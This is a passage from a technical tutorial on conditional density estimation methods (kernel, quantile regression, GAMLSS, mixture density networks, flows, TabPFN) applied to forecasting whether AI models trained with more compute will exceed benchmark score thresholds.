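The developer wants the probability that another model trained with $10^{24}$ operations will score above 60. Estimating the same probability for $10^{25}$ operations is harder because nobody has trained such a model yet.

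### Kernel conditional density estimation

A conditional density is a ratio: the joint density of $x$ and $y$ divided by the density of $x$. In 1969 the statistician Murray Rosenblatt proposed estimating both parts by smoothing and then dividing. The smoothing uses a kernel $K$, a small symmetric bump with an area of one, often a bell curve. Bashtannyk and Hyndman (1998), in *Bandwidth Selection for Kernel Conditional Density Estimation*, write the result as a weighted sum:

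$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,K\!\left(\frac{y-y_i}{b}\right),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{K\bigl((x-x_i)/a\bigr)}{\sum_{j}K\bigl((x-x_j)/a\bigr)}.$$

To make a forecast, the developer weights each past model by how close its compute is to $x$, puts a bump on its score and adds up the weighted bumps. The bandwidth $a$ sets how quickly the weight falls as a model's compute gets further from $x$, and the bandwidth $b$ sets the width of each bump.

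If the kernels are bell-shaped, with $a$ equal to half a power of ten and $b$ equal to 5 points, a forecast at $10^{24}$ gives each model trained with that much compute a weight of 0.176 and each model at $10^{23}$ a weight of 0.024. Models at $10^{22}$ get almost no weight. About 34.5% of the bump around the score of 58 lies above 60, and almost none of any other bump does. The estimated chance of a score above 60 is therefore about 0.176 × 0.345, or 6.1%.

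Nearly all of that probability comes from one model, and it depends on the bandwidth $b$. The probability would be 3.7% with a $b$ of 2.5 points and 9.1% with a $b$ of 10 points. To choose the bandwidths, Bashtannyk and Hyndman suggest first getting a rough $b$ from a formula that assumes normal distributions, then picking the $a$ that gives the best predictions for that $b$, and finally adjusting $b$ using data simulated from a simple fitted model. This is much better than guessing, but it minimises the average error over the whole density, so the chosen bandwidth may suit the middle of the distribution but not the tail.

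The method also needs a lot of data. With one condition, the best bandwidths shrink only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving them takes 64 times as many observations. The average squared error of the density falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many observations. With $d$ conditions, the error falls as $n^{-4/(d+5)}$, so with ten conditions the developer would need about 13 times as many models to halve it.

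With many conditions, few data points are close to any given $x$, and the ratio can become unstable (Reisach, Luedtke and colleagues, 2025, *Transforming Conditional Density Estimation Into a Single Nonparametric Regression Task*). Izbicki and Lee (2017) write in *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation* that most attempts to estimate conditional densities could handle only about three conditions. Chin and colleagues review one way around the problem, which is to replace all the conditions with a single weighted sum and smooth over that. This fails if, for example, compute determines the average score while the quality of the training data determines the spread, because one sum can't represent both.

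Kernel estimates also can't follow a trend beyond the data. At $10^{25}$ operations, the weights shift almost entirely to the five models at $10^{24}$, and the estimated chance of a score above 60 is 6.9%. The forecast hardly changes when compute rises tenfold, although the mean score in the data rises by almost ten points at each step.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits a line or curve to one chosen quantile of the outcome. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, generalised the ordinary sample quantile to linear models. For the $\alpha$ quantile, the method chooses the line with the smallest total pinball loss:

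$$(\hat\beta_0,\hat\beta_1)=\arg\min_{\beta_0,\beta_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_\alpha(\beta_0+\beta_1x_i,\;y_i).$$

Koenker (2017) explains in *Quantile regression 40 years on* that the line quantile regression fits for the $\alpha$ quantile leaves roughly a share $\alpha$ of the observations below it, provided the model has an intercept. The forecaster doesn't need to assume a family for the distribution, but does need to assume that the quantile follows a straight line or some other chosen curve in $x$.

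The fit is easy to find by hand because the invented scores of the same rank lie on a straight line across the three compute levels. The lowest scores, for example, are 18, 24 and 30. With five models at each level, the 0.1 quantile is the lowest score and the 0.9 quantile is the highest, so the 0.9 line runs through 26, 42 and 58, with three models on it and twelve below. Ten times more compute raises the 0.9 quantile by 16 points but the 0.1 quantile by only 6, so the spread grows with compute, which a regression of the mean would miss.

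To get a probability from these lines, the developer fits many values of $\alpha$ and finds the share of them whose fitted quantile is at or below the threshold. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, write this as

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{\hat Q(u\mid x)\le y\}\,du,$$

where $\hat Q(u\mid x)$ is the fitted $u$ quantile. At $10^{24}$ the fitted quantiles are 30, 34, 39, 45 and 58, each for a fifth of the values of $u$. None is above 60, so the estimated exceedance probability is zero. At $10^{25}$ the same lines give 36, 41, 48, 56 and 74, and the probability is 20%.

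That zero does not mean that a score above 60 is impossible. With only five models at each level, the data cannot distinguish the 0.85 quantile from the 0.99 quantile, so the two fitted lines are the same. Estimating extreme quantiles requires an extra assumption about the tail of the distribution.

Quantile lines that are fitted separately can also cross. If the developer extends the lines down to $10^{21}$ operations, the 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 quantiles are 12, 13, 12, 12 and 10. The 0.9 quantile is below the 0.1 quantile, which is impossible in any distribution. Chernozhukov and colleagues attribute such crossings to estimation error, a wrong choice of curve, or both. Straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so a linear model can be right only over a limited range of compute.

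Chernozhukov and colleagues sort the fitted values, which here gives 10, 12, 12, 12 and 13. They prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true quantile curve than the unsorted one. Sorting makes the forecast a valid distribution, but it would still place nearly all scores at $10^{21}$ within a three-point range, only because the lines happen to meet nearby. They generally recommend starting with a richer set of curves, which is less likely to force a crossing.

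### Letting location, scale and shape depend on the conditions

Generalised additive models for location, scale and shape, or GAMLSS, start by choosing a family of distributions. Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, introduced the approach in its full form. Ordinary regression lets only the mean depend on the conditions, while GAMLSS gives every parameter of the family its own equation. In *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007) allow up to four parameters, typically a location, a scale and two that control features such as lopsidedness and tail weight. In its additive form, the equation for parameter $\theta_k$ is

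$$g_k(\theta_k)=\beta_{k0}+\sum_j h_{jk}(x_j).$$

Each $h_{jk}$ is a straight-line or smooth function of one condition. The link function $g_k$ keeps the parameter in its allowed range. For a standard deviation, $g_k$ is usually the logarithm, so the fitted value is always positive. The software fits all the curves together by maximising the likelihood minus a penalty for curves that bend too much.

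For the invented scores, take a normal family and let $x$ be the number of tenfold increases in compute above $10^{22}$. Maximum likelihood gives

$$\mu(x)=21.6+9.8x,\qquad \log\sigma(x)=1.075+0.639x.$$

The standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.89 with each tenfold increase, from 2.9 points at $10^{22}$ to 10.5 at $10^{24}$. At $10^{24}$ the mean is 41.2, and a normal distribution gives a 3.7% chance of exceeding 60. At $10^{25}$ the mean is 51, the standard deviation is 19.9, and the chance is 33%.

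All fifteen scores contribute to these numbers. The models at $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ help determine how the standard deviation grows, which then determines the tail at $10^{24}$. This is why Hohberg, Pütz and Kneib (2019), in *Treatment effects beyond the mean using GAMLSS*, expect GAMLSS to be more precise than quantile regression in sparse tails if the distribution family is appropriate. They recommend quantile regression for questions about one particular quantile and GAMLSS for questions about the whole distribution. GAMLSS quantiles can't cross because they all come from the same fitted distribution.

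The obvious danger is choosing the wrong family of distributions. The normal forecast for $10^{25}$ gives a probability of about 1.2% to impossible scores, those below 0 or above 100. A beta distribution avoids this because it covers only the range from 0 to 1, and some versions put extra probability at exactly 0 and 1. For counts of harmful answers, where most tests may find none, the software offers families with an unusually high probability of zero. Quantile regression handles such counts poorly because it requires a continuous outcome.

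A normal family also can't represent two separate peaks, like those in the addition scores of small models that differed only in their seed. The software can fit a mixture of several distributions, but only if the forecaster thinks to specify one. Hohberg and colleagues recommend diagnostic checks for detecting a family that fits poorly, although fifteen scores are very little data for such checks.

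GAMLSS also assumes that outcomes are independent once the conditions are known. Collections of AI models often break this assumption. Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, include many models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base model. If one base model is unusually good at mathematics, fifty variants of it will probably score well too, and treating them as fifty independent results makes the fit look far more certain than it is.

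### Transformation models

Conditional transformation models avoid choosing a family for the outcome itself. They look instead for a function that turns the outcome into a variable with a known distribution, such as the standard normal. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of this reference distribution, the model in Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann (2012), in *Conditional Transformation Models*, is

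$$P(Y\le v\mid x)=F\bigl(h(v\mid x)\bigr),\qquad h(v\mid x)=\sum_j h_j(v\mid x),$$

where $h$ must increase with $v$. The normal fit above is a special case with $h(v\mid x)=(v-\mu(x))/\sigma(x)$, a straight line in $v$. At $10^{24}$ a score of 60 corresponds to 1.79 on the reference scale, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.79 with a probability of 3.7%. If $h$ can bend, the distribution of scores can be lopsided or have several peaks, even though the reference distribution is a bell curve.

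Older transformation models assumed $h(v\mid x)=h_Y(v)+h_x(x)$, so compute could shift the transformed score but couldn't change its spread or shape. Hothorn and colleagues let each part of $h$ depend on the threshold $v$ and the conditions together, so compute can affect high scores differently from low ones. They still assume that the effects of different conditions add up on the reference scale. If better training data widened the spread only for AI models with a lot of compute, the regression would need a term that combines data quality and compute.

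To fit the model, Hothorn and colleagues treat each threshold as a yes-or-no question: is the score at or below it? For a threshold of 40, the answer is yes for all five models at $10^{22}$, four at $10^{23}$ and three at $10^{24}$. A regression for yes-or-no outcomes can estimate how the probability of a yes depends on compute. Hothorn and colleagues fit all thresholds at once by minimising the total loss over a grid of models and thresholds. With fifteen models and 100 thresholds, the grid would contain 1,500 answers, but these would come from only fifteen independent scores.

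If each question is scored by squared error, the total loss is the continuous ranked probability score, so the procedure trains the model directly on a proper scoring rule.

### Quantile regression forests

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data by the conditions into small groups called leaves. An ordinary forest keeps only the mean outcome in each leaf and averages these means over the trees. *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) keeps all the outcomes in each leaf, so it can estimate a whole distribution.

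For a new condition $x$, the method follows every tree to the leaf that contains $x$. In each tree, the $m$ observations in that leaf have a weight of $1/m$ and all others have a weight of zero. Averaging over the trees gives each observation a final weight $w_i(x)$, and the forecast is

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\le y\}.$$

Suppose half the trees separate the models at $10^{24}$ from the rest, and the other half separate those at $10^{22}$ from the rest. Ignoring the random resampling that forests also use, a new model at $10^{24}$ shares its leaf with five past models in the first half of the trees and with ten in the second. Each past model at $10^{24}$ has a weight of (1/5 + 1/10)/2 = 0.15, and each one at $10^{23}$ has a weight of (0 + 1/10)/2 = 0.05. The estimated chance of a score above 50 is 15%.

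These weights serve the same purpose as the kernel weights, but the forest learns from the data which conditions make two models similar, so it can handle many more conditions. Meinshausen proves that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as data accumulate. The proof assumes, among other things, that leaves contain a growing number of observations but a shrinking share of the total, and that the distribution changes smoothly with the conditions. It doesn't establish how much data this takes, or why forests seem to work as well as they do in practice when many of the conditions are irrelevant.

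The forecast can only reuse outcomes that have already occurred, so no weighting of the fifteen scores gives any probability to a score above 58, at $10^{24}$ or at $10^{25}$. Standard trees also choose splits that separate the means. A condition that changes only the spread may therefore produce few useful splits, and the forest will then mix narrow and wide distributions.

### FlexCode

FlexCode, the method of Izbicki and Lee, turns density estimation into a set of ordinary regressions. It writes the density as a sum of fixed wave-like functions $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, with coefficients that depend on the conditions:

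$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i}\beta_i(x)\,\phi_i(y),\qquad \beta_i(x)=E[\phi_i(Y)\mid x].$$

The functions are orthonormal, meaning that the square of each integrates to one and the product of any two different ones integrates to zero. Multiplying the density $f(y\mid x)$ by $\phi_i(y)$ and integrating over $y$ therefore leaves only $\beta_i(x)$. This integral is also the mean of $\phi_i(Y)$ at condition $x$, which regression methods estimate well. FlexCode computes $\phi_i(y)$ for every outcome in the data and regresses it on the conditions, for each $i$ up to a cutoff $I$.

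FlexCode chooses the cutoff with the smallest estimated squared distance between the fitted density and the true one. It estimates this distance from data held back from the regressions, leaving out a constant that is the same for every cutoff. If the cutoff is too low, the density is too smooth, and if it is too high, random variation in the data creates false bumps.

FlexCode works with any regression method, so it can use one that suits the data. Izbicki and Lee used about 500 variables describing the text of tweets to estimate where they were posted, with a regression method that ignores most irrelevant variables. One ambiguous tweet could have referred to Long Beach in California or Long Beach in Connecticut, and the estimated density reflected both possibilities. A forecast of the mean location would have been somewhere between the two coasts.

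The sum of waves does not have to be a valid density. If we divide the invented scores by 100 and use the functions $1$, $\sqrt2\cos(2\pi y)$ and $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi y)$, averaging each function over the five models at $10^{24}$ gives coefficients of 1, −0.97 and 0.64. The resulting curve peaks near a score of 41, but it is negative above 76 and falls to −0.65 near 91. FlexCode removes negative values afterwards. If the developer sets them to zero and rescales the rest, the chance of a score above 60 is 11%, almost twice the kernel estimate. Three waves are too few to form a narrow peak, so the estimate spreads probability into regions where no model has scored.

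Chin and colleagues report that FlexCode tends to do worse when the spread depends on the conditions. One likely reason is that it uses the same cutoff for every condition. The narrow distribution at $10^{22}$ needs many waves, while the wide one at $10^{24}$ needs fewer, and the extra waves would add false bumps to it.

Reisach and colleagues use a single regression instead of many. Their method, condensité, pairs each observation with random values from the range of possible outcomes. For each pair, it computes the height of a narrow kernel at the distance between the random value and the actual outcome. For the model that scored 58, a random value of 57 would have a large height and a value of 20 would have almost none. A regression then predicts this height from the conditions and the random value, which approximates the density. In one illustration, 5,000 observations with 100 random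 values each gave 500,000 rows of training data. The kernel's width, or bandwidth, has to shrink for the estimate to approach the true density, but a very narrow kernel makes the regression noisier, so the user still has to choose a bandwidth.

### Fixed family or free shape

The three methods fitted in full to the invented scores give very different chances of a score above 60.

| Chance of a score above 60 | At $10^{24}$ operations | At $10^{25}$ operations |
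|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Linear quantile regression | 0% | 20% |
| Normal location-scale model | 3.7% | 33% |

A threshold of 50 lies between observed scores, and at $10^{24}$ the same methods give 19.8%, 20% and 20.1% for it. They disagree only where there are no data. If the developer's cutoff for holding a model back were 5%, it would delay release at $10^{24}$ under the kernel estimate and release the model under the other two. The kernel estimate is the most cautious at $10^{24}$ but the least cautious at $10^{25}$, so no method is always the safe choice.

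A fixed family fills the gap with a formula. The normal model has four fitted numbers, and changing one score slightly would not move its tail much. But it would give an equally precise answer if the family were wrong. The reverse Gumbel distribution, one of the families in the GAMLSS software, has a longer upper tail. With the same means and standard deviations, switching to it raises the chance of exceeding 60 at $10^{24}$ from 3.7% to 5.5%, which would reverse the decision, and the chance of exceeding 70 from 0.3% to 1.7%. The fifteen scores are only about 2.4 times as likely under the reverse Gumbel as under the normal, which is weak evidence for choosing between tails that differ by a factor of five above 70.

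Leaving the shape of the distribution free avoids having to choose a family in advance, but it takes enough data to estimate that shape. Brachem and Kneib (2026), in *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models*, try to combine the advantages of fixed and free shapes. Their transformation model has separate equations for the mean, the standard deviation and the remaining shape. A penalty pulls the shape towards a fixed family unless the data support a departure, so a small data set should give a fit close to the normal location-scale model, while a large one can reveal lopsidedness or a second peak. They applied the model to 13,425 measurements of water conductivity and about 1.2 million daily temperatures, far more observations than most AI forecasters have.

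Even this model is flexible only within a bounded range. Outside that range, its transformation is a straight line, so its tails have the same form as those of the reference distribution, which is normal in all the paper's analyses. A developer who chose the model to avoid assuming a normal distribution would still be assuming normal tails for the most extreme scores.

The same trade-off applies to the curve that links a quantile to compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted several curves for the 0.98 quantile of benchmark scores, each to one period's models, and tested them on the next period's. Separate constants for different ranges of compute had an average coverage error of 1.7 percentage points on the models used for fitting and 2.8 on later ones. An S-shaped curve with four parameters had errors of 1.8 and 2.2 points. A more flexible spline, which includes the S-curve as a special case,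 had errors of 1.8 and 2.4 points. The spline and the S-curve had almost identical pinball losses on later models, so the extra flexibility brought practically no benefit, even with thousands of models in the data.

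## How do mixture density networks and other neural density models work?

The normal location-scale model in the last section can produce only bell curves, and its equations only add up the effects of different conditions. A neural network can represent almost any continuous function of the conditions, including one where the effect of one condition depends on another. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) also allows shapes other than the bell curve by using a network to compute the parameters of a mixture, which is a weighted sum of several normal curves.

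Bishop was interested in problems with more than one correct answer. A robot arm with two joints can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the two sets of joint angles, which puts the hand in the wrong place. On 1,000 test positions, that network's root-mean-square error was 0.058 for an arm one unit long, compared with 0.005 for a mixture density network. Benchmark scores that fall into a high and a low cluster raise the same problem, because there may be almost no models that score near the mean.

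### From six outputs to a density

For a single outcome, a mixture density network has three outputs for each component $k$. Call them $a_k$, $m_k$ and $s_k$. They determine the component's weight, mean and width (its standard deviation):

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad \mu_k=m_k,\qquad \sigma_k=e^{s_k}.$$

The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The exponential makes each width positive. The mean can be any number, so it needs no conversion. With $N(y;\mu,\sigma)$ for the density of a normal distribution, the forecast is

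$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,N\bigl(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose a network with two components outputs $a=(0.847,\,0)$, $m=(35,\,65)$ and $s=(1.609,\,1.609)$ for a planned model. Since $e^{0.847}=2.33$ and $e^0=1$, the weights are 2.33/3.33 = 0.7 and 1/3.33 = 0.3. The means are 35 and 65, and both widths are $e^{1.609}=5$. The mean of the whole forecast is 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 65 = 44, but a score near 44 is unlikely because the density there is only 0.011, compared with 0.056 at 35 and 0.024 at 65.

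A score of 60 is five widths above the lower mean and one width below the upper one. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable,

$$P(Y>60)=0.7\,P(Z>5)+0.3\,P(Z>-1)\approx0+0.3\times0.841=25\%.$$

The forecast has a standard deviation of 14.6. A single normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give only a 14% chance of passing 60.

All six outputs depend on $x$, so the number of peaks can change with the conditions. In one of Bishop's examples, the true distribution has one peak for low and high values of $x$ and three peaks for values in between. The network reproduced this by setting two of its three weights close to zero where there was one peak. Bishop recommends using at least as many components as there are peaks. He expects extra components to do little harm, because the network can shrink their weights or place two of them on the same peak. In this example, five components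 gave almost the same result as three.

### Training by log-likelihood

Training changes the network's internal parameters in small steps to reduce the total log score, $-\sum_i\ln f(y_i\mid x_i)$, over the training data. The direction of each step depends on how likely it is that a given component produced the observed outcome. Bishop calculates this posterior probability, which later authors call the component's responsibility, with Bayes' theorem:

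$$r_k=\frac{w_k\,N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j)}.$$

For one training example with log score $E$, the slopes with respect to the three kinds of output are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_k}=w_k-r_k,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial m_k}=r_k\,\frac{\mu_k-y}{\sigma_k^2},\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_k}=r_k\left(1-\frac{(y-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

Training moves each output in the opposite direction to its slope. If a model with the conditions above scored 60, the upper component is responsible for practically all of it. The slope for its weight is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the weight rises. The slope for its mean is (65 − 60)/25 = 0.2, so the mean falls towards 60. The width stays the same because the score is exactly one width from the mean.

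A score of 50 is equally far from both means, so the responsibilities equal the weights, 0.7 and 0.3. The weights therefore stay the same, while both means move towards 50 and both widths grow. With many such scores in the data, the two peaks would merge.

### How training goes wrong

The total log score has no lower limit because a component can be centered exactly on one training score and become ever narrower. For example, the five invented scores at $10^{24}$ operations are 30, 34, 39, 45 and 58. A mixture could have one component with a weight of 0.8, a mean of 37 and a width of 5.6, covering the four lower scores, and a second with a weight of 0.2, centered on the 58. If the second component's width is 5, the log score for the 58 is 4.1, and the forecast gives a 6.9% chance of exceeding 60.

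Shrinking that width to 0.01 improves the log score for the 58 to −2.1, and every further tenfold reduction improves it by another 2.3. But the chance of exceeding 60 falls to about 0.002%, and the log score for a new model that scored 57 would worsen from 4.2 to 9.2. Bishop points out that the exponential formula keeps widths from reaching zero, but they can still get very close. A forecaster can set a minimum width, or stop training when the log score on held-out data no longer improves.

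Even without a complete collapse, a flexible network can fit accidental features of its training data. In *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) fitted a mixture density network to 3,000 samples from a simple bell-shaped distribution and got a density full of spikes. They argue that penalising large values of the network's parameters, a common protection against overfitting, works less well here because those parameters affect the density only indirectly.

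They add a small random number to every condition and outcome each time the network uses it in training. If the noise has standard deviation $h$, the average loss for an outcome rises by approximately

$$-\frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2\ln f(y\mid x)}{\partial y^2},$$

plus a similar term for each condition. At the top of a narrow spike the second derivative is large and negative, so this is a penalty on spikes. For a normal component that covers a single score, the average loss is $\ln\sigma+h^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. It is smallest when $\sigma=h$, so the component stops shrinking at that width.

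In the example, the chance of exceeding 60 would be 0.5% with noise of 1 point, 3.2% with 2 points and 6.2% with 4 points. Rothfuss and colleagues show that training with noise is equivalent to fitting the network to a kernel density estimate. The noise level is therefore a bandwidth, and it affects the tail as strongly as the bandwidth in the last section. In their experiments, noise consistently worked better than other forms of regularisation for three kinds of neural density model. With only 400 training observations, the networks also outperformed the classical estimators that statisticians usually prefer for small data sets.

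A mixture can also become too smooth when one wide component covers several peaks and the other components go unused, a failure known as mode collapse. If this happened to the forecast with peaks at 35 and 65, the chance of passing 60 would drop from 25% to 14%. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) reports that special regularisation techniques help, but that mode collapse still occurs.

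Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, measured the collapse with the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k$. For two components, the entropy is 0.693 when the weights are equal and zero when one component has all the weight. On data with two equally likely curves, ordinary training gave average entropies between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the step size, and the results varied widely between seeds.

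One reason a merged component can get stuck is that the slope for its mean is divided by the squared width, so a wide component moves slowly. Chen and colleagues multiply this slope by $\sigma_k^2/w_k$, which turns it into $(r_k/w_k)(\mu_k-y)$. A wide component then moves as readily as a narrow one, and a small weight doesn't slow a component either. Their method reached an entropy of 0.693 at every step size on the two curves, and on a simpler problem it needed about 500 steps instead of more than 5,000.

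Better optimisation doesn't prevent overfitting, though. With three of the four optimisers that Chen and colleagues tried, the new method improved the log score on data about robot motion and energy use but made it worse on house prices, which they attribute to overfitting.

The same division by $\sigma^2$ can make a network neglect some of its data. When the network predicts certain examples badly early in training, it can reduce the loss quickly by giving them a large width. If the width goes from 5 to 15, the same error has a ninth as much influence on the mean. For example, if a few models score far above the rest because of better training data, the network may cover them with a wide distribution and never learn the effect of data quality. For forecasts with a single normal component, one remedy is β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor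 as a constant when computing gradients. With $\beta=1$, the factor exactly cancels the division.

### Flows, bins and digits

A conditional normalizing flow has no components that could merge or go unused. It is the transformation model of the last section, with a network in place of the additive formula for $h(y\mid x)$, the function that converts outcomes to the standard normal scale. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the forecast is

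$$f(y\mid x)=\varphi\bigl(h(y\mid x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial h(y\mid x)}{\partial y}.$$

Flows often build $h$ from several layers of splines, which are smooth curves made of short pieces.

$h$ must be steep near the peaks and almost flat between them to reproduce the mixture with peaks at 35 and 65. It would map the scores from 30 to 40 onto 1.45 units of the normal scale, and those from 45 to 55 onto only 0.07. It would map a score of 60 to 0.67, which a standard normal variable exceeds 25% of the time. Flows usually train on the same log score as mixture density networks and can overfit in the same way, by making $h$ steep at individual data points.

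A binned output is simpler. The forecaster divides the range of outcomes into bins, and the network has one output per bin. A softmax turns these outputs into probabilities, and dividing each probability by its bin's width gives the density in that bin.

This method can produce any shape the bins can resolve, and it suits outcomes that take only a few values. But the usual loss doesn't depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome. If a model scores 61, a forecast that put nearly all its probability on 62 has the same loss as one that put it on 20, provided both gave the bin with 61 the same probability. The network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are alike. Outcomes beyond the last bin have zero probability unless the forecaster adds a formula for them.

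Language models can forecast a number one digit at a time, with a probability for each possible next digit. If the first digit of a two-digit score is 6 with probability 0.2, and the digit after a 6 is 5 with probability 0.15, a score of 65 has a probability of 0.03. The probability of a score of 60 or more is the sum of the probabilities that the first digit is 6, 7, 8 or 9. If the number format includes an exponent, the model can forecast quantities of very different sizes. The input can be ordinary text, so nobody has to turn it into a table first. Google researchers used this approach in 2025 to predict the performance of large computing systems from text such as configuration files and logs.

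### Models that learn from a table in context

These methods usually train a network on the forecaster's own data, which may consist of only a few dozen rows. TabPFN and TabICL instead use transformers, the type of network behind language models, which their developers train in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. The forecaster gives the model a table of past conditions and outcomes, along with the conditions of a new case, and the model outputs a distribution for the new outcome without changing its parameters. TabPFN outputs this distribution as probabilities for bins, and TabICL outputs it as quantiles.

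TabPFN can output a full predictive distribution, in the sense of the first section, because of how it is trained. In each synthetic table, it has to predict some of the outcomes from the other rows. Many random processes could have produced those rows, and the best possible forecast averages over these processes, weighted by how well they fit. TabPFN approximates this average, so its forecasts should be wider when the table is small. But the average only covers the kinds of process that generated the synthetic tables. If AI systems' scores depend on compute in a way that is rare in those tables, the forecast can be narrow and wrong.

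### A comparison on 39 data sets

*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) tested how good these distributions are on 39 real data sets about subjects such as house prices, robotics and wages. The data sets had 5 to 563 conditions, and sample sizes ran from 50 to 20,000 rows. The study compared TabPFN-2.5, RealTabPFN-2.5 (a version trained further on real tables) and TabICL with 19 other methods, including linear models with fixed families, quantile trees, FlexCode, a mixture density network, a spline flow and a binned network.

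The six metrics were the log score, the CRPS, two measures of calibration, computing time and the conditional density estimation loss, or CDE loss. The CDE loss comes from the squared distance between the forecast density $\hat f$ and the true density $f$:

$$\int(\hat f-f)^2\,dy=\int\hat f^2\,dy-2\int\hat f f\,dy+\int f^2\,dy.$$

The last term is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The middle integral is the average of $\hat f$ over true outcomes, which the test data can estimate. This leaves a loss for each test outcome $y$ of

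$$L=\int\hat f(z\mid x)^2\,dz-2\hat f(y\mid x).$$

The CDE loss is a proper scoring rule. Lower values are better, and the best forecasts usually have negative values. For the histogram of the ten invented scores in the first section, the integral is 0.042. If the next run scores 37, where the density is 0.06, the loss is 0.042 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.078. If it scores 50, where the density is 0.01, the loss is 0.042 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.022.

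| Results for CDE loss | 50 rows | 1,000 rows | 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of RealTabPFN-2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Average rank of TabPFN-2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Average rank of TabICL | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Best average rank of any other method | 6.6 (linear Student-t) | 8.4 (spline flow) | 4.4 (spline flow) |
| Data sets where a pretrained model was best | 32 of 39 | 36 of 39 | 12 of 16 |

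The pretrained models did best by a wide margin on small and medium tables. Their lead shrank at 20,000 rows, where the other methods had enough data to learn the shape of the distribution. Limited tuning of those other methods may explain part of the lead, because Izbicki and Rodrigues tried only eight random settings for each of the neural networks and most of the tree methods. But they ran the pretrained models with default settings, as a forecaster with little time would.

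The log score and the CRPS gave similar results, except for TabICL. At 20,000 rows, TabICL had the best average rank on the CRPS, 1.7, but fell behind the spline flow on the log score. Izbicki and Rodrigues suspect this happened because they converted TabICL's quantiles into a density, which makes the curve rough. The CRPS doesn't need this conversion because it can be computed directly from the quantiles.

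The two TabPFN versions were less impressive on calibration. One measure was the largest difference, over all levels $u$, between $u$ and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast's $u$ quantile. On this measure, the two versions had average ranks of 4.4 to 4.6 at 50 rows, but these worsened to between 7 and 9 from 5,000 rows upwards, where the mixture density network was usually best. The other measure, the coverage of 90% intervals, showed a similar trend. A developer with thousands of observations who needs reliable probabilities should therefore still try a mixture density network, or correct the pretrained model's probabilities using held-out outcomes.

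Another test used data on about 500,000 galaxies to predict redshift from brightness in five colour bands. TabPFN could take only 50,000 of the galaxies as context, but it still had a better CDE loss, CRPS and log score than every competing method, including those that used all the galaxies.

### Where the pretrained models lost

Izbicki and Rodrigues also examined cases where another method did better. In a data set of handwritten digits, where the outcome takes only a few values, the binned network trained on 50 rows put its probability exactly on those values, while TabPFN spread it around them. The difference was gone at 500 rows. On a set of retail purchases whose outcomes are also nearly discrete, the binned network was still ahead at 20,000 rows.

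AI benchmark scores can be discrete in the same way, since a benchmark with 30 questions has only 31 possible scores. Forecasters with such data should include a binned model in the comparison.

The third case concerned how long computers take to convert videos. With 50 rows, a simple log-normal model with a penalty on large coefficients beat RealTabPFN, especially in the right tail, because the log-normal's skewed shape happened to suit the data. This advantage also disappeared with more rows.

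On a data set of medical images with 384 conditions and 20,000 rows, both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. TabICL ran on the same data and ranked first.

### Two benchmarks based on scoring rules

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared 51 models on 101 data sets, with at most 2,400 training rows each. In the September results, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 led on the CRPS with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, far ahead of RealTabPFN-2.5 at 18.21. The winners in Izbicki and Rodrigues's comparison were thus already out of date, although the differences in actual scores among the best models were negligible.

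Both teams found that pretrained models forecast distributions better than boosted decision trees, which until recently were the standard choice for tabular data. But ScoringBench can't confirm the finding about mixture density networks and calibration, because the conventional models it tested were mainly boosted trees and other kinds of network. Landsgesell and colleagues also admit that the limit of 2,400 rows may favour pretrained models.

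ScoringBench uses many more scoring rules, and the ranking of the models changes from one rule to another. No model matches the true distribution with limited data, and each proper rule penalises the remaining errors differently. A forecaster who cares about high outcomes should therefore compare models with a rule that gives more weight to those outcomes.

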